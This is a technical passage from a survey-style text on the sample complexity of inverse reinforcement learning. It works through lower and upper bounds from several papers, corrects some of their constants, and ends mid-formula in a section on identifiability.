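The simplex is easy to describe in the original coordinates. In instance i, the second action sends extra probability to state i, taking it from one other state in each row. If that state is j, the row of P₁ − P₂ has ε/√2 in position j, −ε/√2 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so its inequality is R_j ≥ R_i. Together, the rows require state i to have the lowest reward.

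The expert avoids the second action because it leads to the worst state slightly too often. To explain the expert, the learner has to identify that state. With three states, the cones are three 120° wedges that fill the plane, one for each state that could be the worst.

Corollary 4.1 sets ε = 1/√(2n(n − 1)). With 100 states, the expert's action leads to each state with probability 1%. The second action leads to the bad state with probability 1.5%, to one other state with probability 0.5%, and to each of the rest with probability 1%.

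### From divergence to the two corollaries

The data are a trajectory of m states, which contains m − 1 transitions. Every row of P₂ is within distance ε of the uniform distribution, so rows from two instances are at most 2ε apart and none of their entries is below 1/n − ε. Komanduru and Honorio use this to bound the KL divergence of one transition by

2nε²/(1 − nε),

and the chain rule multiplies the bound by m − 1. Fano's inequality with n equally likely instances then gives an error probability of at least

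1 − [(m − 1)·2nε²/(1 − nε) + log 2]/log n.

Corollary 4.1 puts in the value of ε above. Any learner has an error probability of at least ½ if

m ≤ (n − 1)(½ log n − log 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1.

For 100 states, the right-hand side is 99 × 1.609 × 0.289 + 1 = 47.1. A learner with a trajectory of up to 47 samples therefore picks the wrong instance at least half the time, averaged over the family. With four states or fewer, the formula gives no useful bound because ½ log n is no larger than log 2.

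The second corollary leaves β free and sets ε = β√(n − 2). The error probability is at least ½ if

m ≤ (½ log n − log 2)(1 − nβ√(n − 2))/(2n(n − 2)β²) + 1.

With 7 states and β = 0.0032, this is about 372.

The two corollaries give sample requirements of order n log n and log n/(n²β²). The paper writes both with O, which denotes an upper bound. The proof shows that fewer samples are not enough, so the correct symbol is Ω.

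The factor log n comes from having n candidates, and the factor n comes from how few transitions are informative. With 100 states, only about one transition in a hundred lands on the state that matters. A simple rule is to guess the state that the second action reaches most often. This rule is right about half the time after roughly 2,500 transitions, and the number of transitions it needs also grows as n log n. The order n log n is therefore correct for this family with this ε.

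The n log n result holds for one particular margin β for each n, so quoting it without β would be a mistake. The bound in the second corollary grows without limit as β shrinks, so the worst case over all strictly separable problems is infinite.

### Checking the constants

The paper's relation between ε and β comes from a lemma about the angle between a cone's central direction and the perpendiculars to its sides. For the simplex, the lemma implies that the cosine of this angle is at least √(n/(n − 2)), which is impossible because that value is greater than 1. The proof uses the distance from a corner to the opposite edge of its face as a lower bound on the distance from that corner to the plane through the edge, but it is an upper bound.

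The error doesn't invalidate the corollaries for n above 4, because we can find the margin directly. The reward that gives −1 to the bad state and 0 to the others satisfies every inequality with a margin of ε/√2. That is larger than the paper's β = ε/√(n − 2), so the instances are better separated than the corollaries require.

We can turn this into a stronger bound. For a required margin of β, let the second action move a probability of exactly β into the bad state. Use the uniform distribution as the reference in Fano's inequality. The divergence per transition is then about nβ² for small nβ, and the learner needs at least about

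(½ log n − log 2)/(nβ²)

transitions. This is of order log n/(nβ²), a factor of n more than the paper's second corollary. The same approach with the paper's original ε raises the figure for 100 states from 47 to 609.

The table shows how far apart the calculations are for 7 states, two actions, β = 0.0032 and success half the time.

| Calculation | Samples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the second corollary | 372 |
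| Lower bound with the direct margin and divergence | 3,900 |
| Guessing the most-visited state, on the same instances | about 16,000 |
| Upper bound from 2019, with γ = 0.1 | about 800 million |

### The upper bound from 2019

The last row comes from an algorithm that works on every β-strictly separable problem. It estimates the transition probabilities, computes an estimate F̂ of each vector F, and finds the reward R with the smallest total absolute value that satisfies ⟨F̂,R⟩ ≥ 1 for every F̂.

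The guarantee takes a few lines. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within e of the truth. The reward that achieves the margin β, divided by β − e, satisfies all the estimated inequalities. Its total absolute value is 1/(β − e), so the algorithm's answer is no larger than that. Replacing F̂ with the true F changes each inequality by at most e times this size, which leaves

⟨F,R⟩ ≥ 1 − e/(β − e).

The right-hand side is at least zero when e ≤ β/2, so the learner has to estimate the dynamics to within half the margin. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√m with m samples, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/β².

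With k actions, Komanduru and Honorio give the requirement as order n² log(nk)/β², which the abstract of the 2019 paper shortens to n² log(nk). The gap between this upper bound and the later lower bound of n log n is larger than the factor of n in the abstract's version, because the hard instances behind the lower bound have a margin β of at most about 1/(2n). With that margin, the upper bound becomes order n⁴ log n. The theorem also divides by α, the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. Since there are n states, α is at most 1/n, which adds at least another factor of n to the upper bound.

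Most of this gap probably comes from loose analysis. The upper bound requires accurate estimates of all the transition probabilities, while a learner facing the hard family only has to find one state. But other separable problems may be harder than this family, so the best achievable rate could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the definition of β-strict separability and the upper bound to states on a continuous interval. They represent the dynamics by a table of coefficients. If a K × K table is accurate enough, their algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ using on the order of K² log(K/δ) samples. They don't prove a lower bound.

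### The environment is what has to be learned

In the lower bound, the learner knows from the start that the expert always takes a₁ and that a₁ has the same uniform transitions in every instance. Only the other action's transitions are unknown. For their version of the problem, Dexter and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy is known exactly, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the learner can sample a transition from any state.

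An optimal expert never takes the second action, so its demonstrations have the same distribution in all n instances, and the KL divergence between instances is zero. A learner that only watched the expert would guess the right instance with probability 1/n, however long it watched. The samples counted in the corollaries are transitions under the second action, so they have to come from someone other than the expert. If the learner picks between the two actions at random, only half of its transitions are informative, and the figure of 609 roughly doubles.

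Conversely, a learner that knows the dynamics and the expert's policy needs no samples, because it can write down the inequalities and solve them. The lower bound is irrelevant for a game with known rules, such as chess, though solving a system with so many states may still be computationally hard.

The restriction to state rewards matters just as much. If the reward may depend on the action, the learner can give 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to every other action. The expert then collects the highest possible reward at every step, and any deviation lowers that step's reward by exactly 1, whatever the dynamics. The learner can therefore find a reward that explains the expert without knowing anything about the environment. But this reward only restates the policy, so it is useless for predicting what the expert would do somewhere new.

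The theorem thus bounds how much exploration of an environment is needed to express a known policy as a preference over states. Because m counts this exploration, it is incorrect to cite the theorem as a bound on the number of demonstrations that inverse reinforcement learning needs.

### The simulations

Komanduru and Honorio also tested five methods on simulated problems with 7 states, 7 actions, γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032. The methods were their own algorithm from 2019, Ng and Russell's linear programme, a multiplicative-weights method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and a method based on Gaussian processes. A trial counted as a success if the learned reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. All five methods succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the sample size was near or below the bound, and improved only with far more data.

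A second experiment compared the first two methods at a β of about 0.0056. The text describes 5 states and 5 actions, while the caption gives 7 of each. The corollary gives about 114 samples for 5 states and 117 for 7, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison.

These results provide very little support for the bound, although the paper presents them as visible support. The bound guarantees that every algorithm does badly on average over one specially built family of problems. The experiments follow the set-up of the 2019 paper, which generated the transition probabilities at random and checked that the problems were separable. A method could solve such a problem with ten samples without contradicting the theorem. Failures near 372 samples are also uninformative, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

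An experiment to test the bound would draw instances from the hard family and average the success rate over them. If a method succeeded more than half the time with fewer than 372 samples, the proof would contain a mistake. The calculation above suggests that even good methods would fail on this family with ten times as many samples.

### A finite set of candidates

Metelli and colleagues object that the analysis is limited to identifying a reward function within a finite set, and does not evaluate how accurately a learner recovers the feasible reward set. (They also describe the result as a number of trajectories, although m is the number of samples in a single trajectory.)

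The finite set is a weaker objection than it seems, because every proof by Fano's inequality reduces the problem to a finite family, including part of the critics' own proof. Here the learner may output any reward vector, and the bound still applies because any strictly valid answer identifies the instance.

The second half of the objection is stronger. The 2021 theorem counts a reward as a success if it makes the expert's policy strictly optimal and as a failure otherwise. This criterion has no degree of accuracy that more data could improve, and it treats two rewards in the same cone as equally good even if they would lead to different behaviour once the dynamics changed. Finding one member of the cone is therefore not enough for someone who wants to use the learned reward in another environment.

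## Learning every reward compatible with the demonstrations

When many rewards explain the same behaviour, demonstrations can't identify the true one. Metelli and colleagues therefore have the learner recover the whole feasible reward set and leave the choice among its members for later. In their setting, a task lasts H steps, and rewards range from −1 to 1 and may differ between steps. The learner can query any state, action and step any number of times. Each query returns a random next state and the expert's action in the queried state.

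A two-step example shows what such a set looks like. In the first state the expert takes a₁, which leads to state X with probability ½ + γ and to state Y otherwise. The alternative, a₂, leads to X or Y with equal probability. Let b be the immediate reward of a₁ minus that of a₂, and let x be the expert's reward in X minus its reward in Y. Taking a₁ is optimal when

b + γx ≥ 0.

The expert may take a₁ because its immediate reward is higher, because it leads to the better state more often, or for both reasons. With γ = 0.05, the immediate reward for a₂ could even be 0.1 higher than for a₁, provided X is better than Y by 2.

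### The explicit form of the set

A single formula generates every feasible reward. Choose any values Vₕ(s) for each state and step, with zero after the last step, and any penalties Aₕ(s,a) ≥ 0. Then set

rₕ(s,a) = Vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′|s,a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Aₕ(s,a)·Nₕ(s,a),

where the sum runs over next states s′, and Nₕ(s,a) is 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s at step h and 0 otherwise.

Vₕ(s) is the total reward the expert will collect from state s onwards. The first two terms set each action's reward to the part of Vₕ(s) that later steps don't supply, so the expert's total equals Vₕ(s). An action the expert never takes earns less by the amount of its penalty. Conversely, every feasible reward has this form, with V equal to the expert's actual value. Some choices of V and A produce rewards outside [−1, 1], and the set excludes these.

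The learner can pick V and A freely, so the only unknowns in the formula are the transition probabilities and which actions the expert never takes. How often the expert takes the other actions doesn't matter, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

### How far apart two sets are

To state a sample complexity, Metelli and colleagues need a distance between the true set of rewards and the estimated one. They define the distance between two rewards as their largest difference at any state, action and step. For the distance between two sets, they use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The intervals [0, 1] and [0, 3], for instance, are a distance 2 apart, because the point 3 is 2 away from the nearest point in [0, 1].

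In the two-step example, the feasible sets for γ = 0.05 and γ = 0 are 0.05 apart. The set for γ = 0.05 contains a reward with b = −0.1 and x = 2, while every reward in the set for γ = 0 must have b ≥ 0. Raising the reward of a₁ by 0.05 and lowering that of a₂ by 0.05 brings b to 0, and no other reward in either set needs a larger change to enter the other set.

Small errors in the transition probabilities always have small effects of this kind. If the expert's policy is known, let ρ be the largest value of

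(H − h + 1) · Σ |pₕ(s′|s,a) − p̂ₕ(s′|s,a)|

over states, actions and steps. The true and estimated sets are then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ) apart. To prove it, take any feasible reward with its V and A, and put the estimated probabilities into the formula instead of the true ones. The new reward explains the expert in the estimated environment and differs from the old one by at most ρ. It may exceed the limits of ±1 slightly, so the proof shrinks it by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, which keeps it feasible. A learner can therefore estimate the environment and compute the set from the estimate.

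### One hidden action

Metelli and colleagues combine two families of hard instances to prove their lower bound. The first is a version of the two-step example in which X and Y last for the remaining k steps. The expert's action now leads to X or Y with equal probability. In the base environment, every other action does the same, but in the alternative, one of them, a, leads to X with probability ½ + ε′.

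To bound the distance between the two feasible sets, consider a reward function that gives −1 per step in X and 1 per step in Y, with an immediate reward of 1 for a and 1 − 2ε′k for the expert's action. In the alternative environment, the later return of a is 2ε′k lower than that of the expert's action, so the two actions tie and the reward function is feasible. In the base environment, the later returns are equal, so the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as a. The nearest reward function that meets this condition changes both immediate rewards by ε′k, so the sets are at least ε′k apart.

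A learner with accuracy ε must tell the two environments apart if their sets are more than 2ε apart, that is, if ε′ exceeds 2ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, it must distinguish a probability of 50% from one of 52%. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a minimum of about 4,000 samples of that action, in that state and at that step, for a failure probability of δ = 0.01. In general the number is of order

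k²·log(1/δ)/ε².

The factor k² appears because the effect of a small shift in probability on the reward can add up over all the remaining steps, so smaller shifts matter when more steps remain.

### Many next states

The additional factor of S comes from the second family. In this family, the expert's action leads to each of m next states with probability 1/m. Another action leads to state j with probability (1 + ε′vⱼ)/m, where each vⱼ is +1 or −1. The signs must sum to zero so that the probabilities add up to one.

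For each sign vector, some feasible reward pays −vⱼ in state j. This reward makes the other action unattractive in the future, so the action can pay more at once without becoming better than the expert's. Under a different sign vector, the future losses are smaller and the same reward may no longer be feasible. The proof uses a packing of at least 2^(m/5) balanced sign vectors, any two of which differ in at least m/16 places. With k steps remaining, their feasible sets are at least ε′k/32 apart. Each sample has a KL divergence of at most 2ε′² from the uniform distribution, so Fano's inequality requires a number of samples of order

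m·k²/ε².

The factor m appears because the learner must be accurate for every reward at once. Suppose a learner draws 10,000 samples from a uniform distribution over 100 next states. For one fixed reward that is +1 in half the states and −1 in the other half, the standard error of the estimated average reward is 0.01. But the Hausdorff distance also covers the reward whose signs match those of the errors in all 100 estimated probabilities, and for that reward the errors add up to about 0.08 on average. Reducing this error to 0.01 takes about 64 times as many samples.

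Earlier analyses chose a reference reward from each set in advance and checked only whether the other set contained a reward close to it. According to Metelli and colleagues, the number of samples needed then grows in proportion to SA instead of S²A.

### Copies over states and steps

Either kind of problem can occur in almost any state, for any action that the expert doesn't take, and at almost any step. If transitions may differ between steps, samples from one combination contain no information about the others. A learner in the base environment must therefore check all of them. There are about SAH combinations, and each needs of order H²·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples, which gives

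H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can use a sample from one step to learn about the others, and H³ becomes H². Metelli and colleagues prove that uniform sampling matches both rates up to logarithmic factors. This method queries every combination equally often and computes the set from the estimates.

Their published theorem gives only these orders, for ε ≤ 1/64, δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. The first preprint by Metelli and colleagues also printed constants. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The preprint's formula gives

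(20³ × 10 × 4)/(1024 × 0.1²) × (½·log 100 + 10/5) ≈ 134,000

samples, or 13,400 if transitions are the same at every step.

The proof doesn't support these figures for a problem this small. Its second family needs the number of next states to be a multiple of 16, with an equal number of states leading to them, so it requires at least 34 states in all. With fewer states, the order in the theorem still follows from the hidden-action family, because δ ≤ 1/32 makes log(1/δ) at least 3.5. The hidden-action part of the proof does cover the example, and it gives the second row of the table after we restore a factor of 1/32 missing from one line of the proof.

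| Calculation | Transitions vary by step | Same transitions at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the preprint | 134,000 | 13,400 |
| Hidden-action proof | 116,000 | 52,000 |
| Hidden action, without the waiting state | 2.4 million | 350,000 |
| Upper bound for uniform sampling | 74 billion | 3.7 billion |

The third row uses the same idea with less waste. In the published construction, the agent first passes through a waiting state and reaches the difficult states at a random step, which makes the proof easy to extend to learners that can only run whole trajectories. A learner that can query any state directly doesn't need the waiting state, so we can place a hidden action in any of 8 states at any of 19 steps and use the exact divergence.

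Even so, the upper bound is about 30,000 times larger than the best lower bound. The phrase "up to logarithmic factors" leaves out part of this gap, since one logarithm in the upper bound is about 31 here. The theorem shows how the number of samples needed scales with H, S, A and ε, but neither bound usefully estimates that number for this small problem.

### What the expert contributes

These calculations assume that the learner knows the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, learning the policy takes one query for each pair of state and step, or 200 in the example. As in Komanduru and Honorio's bound, nearly all the samples go towards learning the environment.

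An expert that sometimes switches between equally good actions is harder to learn from. Suppose it takes a second action 1% of the time. Every compatible reward must then make the two actions equally good. A learner that never sees the second action would accept a reward of 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The nearest reward that treats them equally gives both 0, so missing the second action causes an error of 1.

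Metelli and colleagues prove that if the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least π_min, the learner may need at least

SH·log(1/δ) / (8·log(1/(1 − π_min)))

queries to the expert. With π_min = 1% this is about 11,500 in the example. The number doesn't depend on ε, because the learner has to detect whether an action ever occurs, and it grows without limit as π_min approaches zero.

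### Restricting the reward can make the set unlearnable

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-step example, this forces a₁ and a₂ to pay the same at once, so b = 0 and the condition becomes

γx ≥ 0.

Only the sign of γ now matters, and it determines which state must be at least as good as the other.

When the two environments have ½ + γ and ½ − γ, for a tiny positive γ, the first permits a reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y, but the nearest permitted reward in the second is 0 in both states. The two restricted sets are therefore a distance of 1 apart, however close the environments are. Without the restriction, a bonus of 2γ for a₁ over a₂ would have kept the original reward feasible. Metelli and colleagues give this example with some signs reversed, which is equivalent by symmetry.

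Le Cam's method turns this jump into an impossibility result. An estimate less than ½ away from the true set would reveal which environment the learner is in. But n samples of a₁ have a total KL divergence of only about 8γ²n, so being right 95% of the time in both environments takes at least

log 5/(8γ²) ≈ 0.2/γ²

samples. That is about 2,000 for γ = 0.01 and 200,000 for γ = 0.001, and there is no upper limit as γ shrinks. Whatever sample size someone fixes in advance, some pair of environments defeats every learner.

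Metelli and colleagues argue more cautiously from their example that a learner can't efficiently recover such a set by estimating the transition model. They add in a footnote that state-only rewards may still be learnable in general. The argument from Le Cam's method covers every way of estimating the set, including those that don't estimate transitions, but it keeps the same target set and requires one sample size to work for all environments. For any fixed nonzero γ, a finite sample is enough. The problem would therefore be learnable if γ had a known minimum size, which would play much the same role as the margin β in Komanduru and Honorio's bound.

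The loss from this error depends on where the learner will use the reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 in X and −1 in Y, and the learner ranks Y above X. In the original environment, choosing a₂ instead of a₁ loses only 2γ. In a new environment where one action always leads to X and another always leads to Y, the same mistake loses 2.

The smaller class of rewards is harder to learn here because restricting the rewards changes the required answer while the class of environments stays the same. Shrinking the class of environments could not make the worst case harder. The unrestricted set is the region b ≥ −γx, whose boundary tilts slightly as γ changes sign. The restricted set is the part of the line b = 0 inside that region. Because the boundary is nearly parallel to the line, a slight tilt moves one half of the line out of the region and the other half in.

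### Two more restrictions

A reward that depends on the state and action but not on the step causes a similar jump. Suppose there are two steps, and in state X the expert takes a₂ at the first and a₁ at the second. Since nothing follows the second step, the reward for a₁ in X must be at least as high as the reward for a₂. The expert can then prefer a₂ at the first step only if it leads to a higher expected reward at the second.

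Let a₂ keep the agent in X with probability ½ + γ, while a₁ does so with probability ½. For positive γ, staying in X must be at least as good as moving to Y, and for negative γ the order reverses. Metelli and colleagues use rewards of 1 for a₁ in X and ½ in Y, and obtain a distance of ¼. Using 1 for both actions in X and −1 in Y raises the distance to 1. (The main text of their paper swaps the expert's two actions and sets a gap between their rewards at which the expert's policy is no longer optimal. The appendix has a version that works.)

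The third restriction requires every action the expert doesn't take to be worse by at least a fixed margin β. In the original two-step example, b and x can each be at most 2, so for positive γ the largest possible margin is 2 + 2γ. If β = 2.1, exactly one combination of b and x satisfies the requirement at γ = 0.05 and none does at any smaller γ, so an arbitrarily small change in γ can empty the set.

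This example replaces the paper's own, which compares probabilities of ½ + ε and ½ − ε and concludes that the second set is empty. That set isn't empty, because swapping the rewards of X and Y gives the second environment the same margin as the first. The conclusion is correct for a probability of ½, which the appendix uses in its calculation.

The sum-to-zero constraint on item scores does not cause this problem. On a connected comparison graph, it only picks one of many equivalent score vectors, and if the scores are bounded, a small change in the preference probabilities moves that vector only slightly. The restrictions in this section instead remove rewards that have no equivalent among those that remain. One can check a proposed restriction by changing the transitions slightly and testing whether a small change in the reward, within the restricted class, keeps the expert optimal.

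### From the set to a policy

Even with an accurate set, the learner doesn't know which reward to use. If the estimated set is within ε of the true one, it contains some reward within ε of the expert's actual reward. Metelli and colleagues show that a policy optimal for that nearby reward loses at most 2Hε. But the set also contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. They leave open how their guarantee relates to rules that select a single reward, such as the one with the largest margin.

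The factor 2H makes the guarantee on policy loss weak unless ε is small. With 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 4, and reducing that limit to 1 takes ε = 0.025 and about 16 times as many samples. The lower bound doesn't carry over to policy loss, because a learned set of rewards can be inaccurate in ways that don't affect the best policy. Metelli and colleagues leave lower bounds for policy loss to future work.

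A closely related problem starts with the policy instead. In reward-free exploration, a learner explores an environment without seeing any reward, and must later find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. Both problems require transition estimates that are accurate for every possible reward, and Metelli and colleagues build their second family much like the hard instances for reward-free exploration. The lower bound known for that problem at the time was of order

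H²SA/ε² · (H·log(1/δ) + S),

so the part with S² had one factor of H fewer than in their own result. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, reports that Ridel and Cohen have since proved a bound of order S²AH³/ε² for reward-free exploration, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The two rates now look the same, but they count different things. Reward-free exploration counts whole episodes of H steps, and ε is a loss in value, whereas Metelli and colleagues count single transitions and measure the error in the reward.

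Wang also works out how much a learner saves when it knows the candidate rewards in advance. The task is to find a near-optimal policy for every weighted average of m known rewards, using one set of samples. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, this takes

SAH³/ε² · min{S, log(em)}

samples, where future rewards are discounted and H stands for 1/(1 − discount factor). With 100 states and ten rewards, the last factor is 3.3 instead of 100. Most of the cost of preparing for every reward therefore disappears if the developers can write down ten objectives and need only mixtures of them.

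### Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

A learner often has only a fixed set of trajectories and can't query arbitrary states. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies this case. A behaviour policy, which may be the expert's own, determines which states appear in the data, and the expert supplies an action for each state.

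No method can guarantee an accurate reward for a state that never appears in such data. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure errors only in states that a chosen policy π visits. At each step, they average the difference between π's values under the true and estimated rewards over the states π visits, then take the largest average across steps.

Zhao and colleagues also use a stricter measure of the distance between the sets. For each choice of V and A, the explicit formula gives one reward under the true environment and one under the estimated environment. Their measure compares these two rewards, whereas the Hausdorff distance compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set. For any given distance between rewards, their measure is therefore at least as large as the Hausdorff distance.

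The algorithm uses pessimism, as in the earlier bounds for preferences, and never gives a state and action a higher reward than the true one for the same V and A. It therefore can't overestimate the value of the policy it picks, so only its error on an optimal policy π can cause a loss. If the values of π under the true and the estimated reward differ by at most ε, the loss is at most ε, without the factor of 2H.

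The argument requires accuracy only along π. When π is the expert's policy, the expert's demonstrations can be enough, even though they never show what the other actions do. A pessimistic learner can give those actions low rewards and still return a policy that does nearly as well as the expert. This guarantee applies to the original environment and doesn't establish how good the untried actions are. For transfer to a different environment, Zhao and colleagues need additional assumptions about how similar the two environments are.

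The number of trajectories K depends on C*, a coefficient that measures how well the behaviour policy covers π. The lower bound is of order

H²SC*·min(S,A)/ε²,

while the algorithm needs on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε², ignoring logarithms. Zhao and colleagues describe their sample complexities as nearly optimal. The ratio of the two bounds is H² when there are at least as many actions as states, and H²S/A otherwise. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps it is 1,000, so the best rate for this setting is still quite uncertain.

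One factor of S in the upper bound comes from covering all possible choices of V. If the learner needs accurate rewards only for a finite list of choices of V, the logarithm of the list's length can replace that factor, as in Wang's result. Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for learners that can explore. It collects data through reward-free exploration, then applies the pessimistic method.

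### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states S, which makes them unusable for a problem such as dialogue, where almost every conversation is new. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers often assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The number of samples can then depend on d instead of S.

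Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this linearity assumption isn't enough to learn the feasible reward set efficiently, because the set depends on what the expert does in every state, including very rare ones. Suppose the reward has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and the second feature matters only in a state that occurs once in a million demonstrations. The expert's choice there determines whether θ₂ must be positive or negative. Seeing that state even once with 95% probability takes about three million demonstrations. Until then, the learner can't tell which sign θ₂ must have, even though the linearity assumption holds exactly.

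Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward is feasible with a measure of how compatible it is with the expert. For a reward r, the measure is

best possible value under r − the expert's value under r.

This quantity is zero if the expert is optimal from the starting state, and small if the expert is nearly optimal. In the example, getting the sign of θ₂ wrong changes it by at most |θ₂| divided by a million, so a learner that has never seen the rare state can still estimate the quantity accurately.

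Because the reward is linear in the features, the expert's value is the inner product of θ and the expert's average total features, so d averages from the demonstrations give the expert's value under every reward at once. The learner can use reward-free exploration to estimate the best possible value. CATY-IRL, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues, estimates compatibility, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

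Compatibility also removes the jump for state-only rewards. In the two-step example, a reward of −1 in X and 1 in Y has a measure of 2γ when the probability is ½ + γ, and zero when it is ½ − γ. The reward is infeasible in the first environment and feasible in the second, but its measure differs by only 2γ.

Dividing a reward by ten also divides its measure by ten, so a threshold on the measure is meaningful only if the rewards have a common scale. The zero reward is always perfectly compatible with the demonstrations. The measure also depends on the original environment, so two rewards with the same small measure can make opposite actions optimal in a new environment. This happens with the rewards for X and Y when the learner can choose directly between the two states.

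## Demonstrations by a noisy expert, and in several environments

Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, so a noisy expert's mistakes reveal the size of its preferences, which an optimal expert hides. In the usual model of a noisy expert, called the Boltzmann model, an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. For a one-step problem with a linear reward,

π_θ(a|s) = exp(β⟨θ,φ(s,a)⟩) / Σ_b exp(β⟨θ,φ(s,b)⟩),

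where β is the rationality coefficient. With two actions, the log-odds of the expert's choice equal β times the reward difference.

### How much one choice reveals

Suppose a learner wants to tell θ from θ + v in a single state. Let x be the features of the chosen action minus the average features of the expert's choices. The KL divergence between the two policies is then exactly

KL = log E[exp(β⟨v,x⟩)],

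where the average is over the choices of an expert with parameter θ. Since x averages to zero, the first-order term vanishes for small v, which leaves

KL ≈ ½β²·E⟨v,x⟩² = ½β²·vᵀΣv,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. With many states, Σ is averaged over them too. The divergence is therefore half the squared rationality coefficient times the variance of the feature difference in the direction v. For two equally good actions and β = 1, this gives the factor of ⅛ used earlier for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

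Σ plays the role of the data covariance, except that the expert's own choices now determine it. For a lower bound, we can reuse the sign construction on the eigenvectors of Σ. If the steps are of order 1/(β√n), Σ hardly changes across the family when n is large. Assouad's lemma then gives an expected squared error in the data norm of at least about

0.074·d/(β²n),

compared with d/(β²n) for maximum likelihood.

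In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a bound of the same order for tasks with several steps. Their expert maximises the total reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are, so it accounts for its own later randomness when it values an action. In the formula for Σ, x becomes the change in expected total features caused by an action, relative to the expert's average choice, and the contributions are summed over the steps.

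The proof applies Fano's inequality to at least 8^d parameters. It shows that for every learner, there is some expert in the family for which the squared error is at least 0.000145·d/(β²n) with probability at least ½. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the rationality coefficient, so its formula looks different.) The constant 0.000145 is about 6,900 times smaller than the one for maximum likelihood.

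The theorem is more informative than the bounds for optimal experts in two respects. First, the learner already knows the environment, so n actually counts demonstrations. Second, the bound is local, meaning that for large n it holds in any small neighbourhood of any θ that the data can identify, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few specially chosen rewards.

### Random experts and nearly perfect ones

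The expert's choices contain almost no information about the size of a reward difference if β is either close to zero or very large. For two actions whose rewards differ by u, the information about u in one choice is

β²·σ(βu)·(1 − σ(βu)).

This is largest when βu is about 2.4. The most informative expert therefore picks the worse action about once in 12 choices. The table shows how many choices maximum likelihood needs, under the large-sample approximation, to estimate a difference of u = 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

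| β | Expert picks the better action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 121 million |

The experts at the two ends of the table are hard to learn from for different reasons. With β = 0.1, the learner struggles to find out which action is better. With β = 10, one choice almost certainly shows which action is better, but the learner can't tell a difference of 1 from a difference of 2 until it has seen enough choices to expect a mistake among them.

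A bound in the data norm does not show this problem, because Σ shrinks along with the information. For the expert with β = 10, an estimate of 2 instead of 1 has a data-norm error of only 0.007. The upper bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies only when n exceeds a multiple of 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For this expert, 1/λ is about 22,000.

### Choosing among whole trajectories

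In maximum-entropy IRL, the expert chooses among all trajectories that start in the same state, picking each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a Plackett–Luce choice among all these trajectories. They assume deterministic transitions, for which the model matches the step-by-step expert above with β = 1.

They prove that the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

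N²·(d + log(1/δ))/n,

plus a small regularisation term, where N is the largest number of trajectories from any starting state. The data norm here gives equal weight to the feature differences of all pairs of trajectories. A second theorem bounds the policy loss of a pessimistic learner. The abstract calls this the "first sample complexity bound for max-entropy IRL", but both results are upper bounds, and the paper proves no lower bound for demonstrations.

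The factor N² makes the guarantee very weak. A task with 20 steps and two actions per step has about a million trajectories, so N² is about 10¹². The factor comes from the analysis, not from the difficulty of the problem. If all trajectories have similar total rewards, Σ is half the matrix in the paper's norm, so maximum likelihood has a squared error of about 2d/n in large samples. Unequal rewards multiply this error by at most e^(2R), where R is the range of total rewards. The newer upper bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour doesn't contain the number of trajectories, and for deterministic transitions it matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

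Random transitions can also make their algorithm mistake luck for preference, because it looks for a reward whose expert would collect the same average features as the demonstrations. Suppose one action leads to a place X with probability 55% and the other with probability 45%, and the expert is nearly indifferent between them. Whether a demonstration reaches X has a variance of 0.25, but the expert's choice accounts for only 0.0025 of it. Matching features therefore takes 100 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood, which uses the expert's choices directly. But with random transitions the likelihood objective is no longer convex in general, so standard optimisation may fail to find the best reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves the best rate.

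### What unlimited demonstrations leave free

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that produces a given noisy policy π. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

r(s,a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′),

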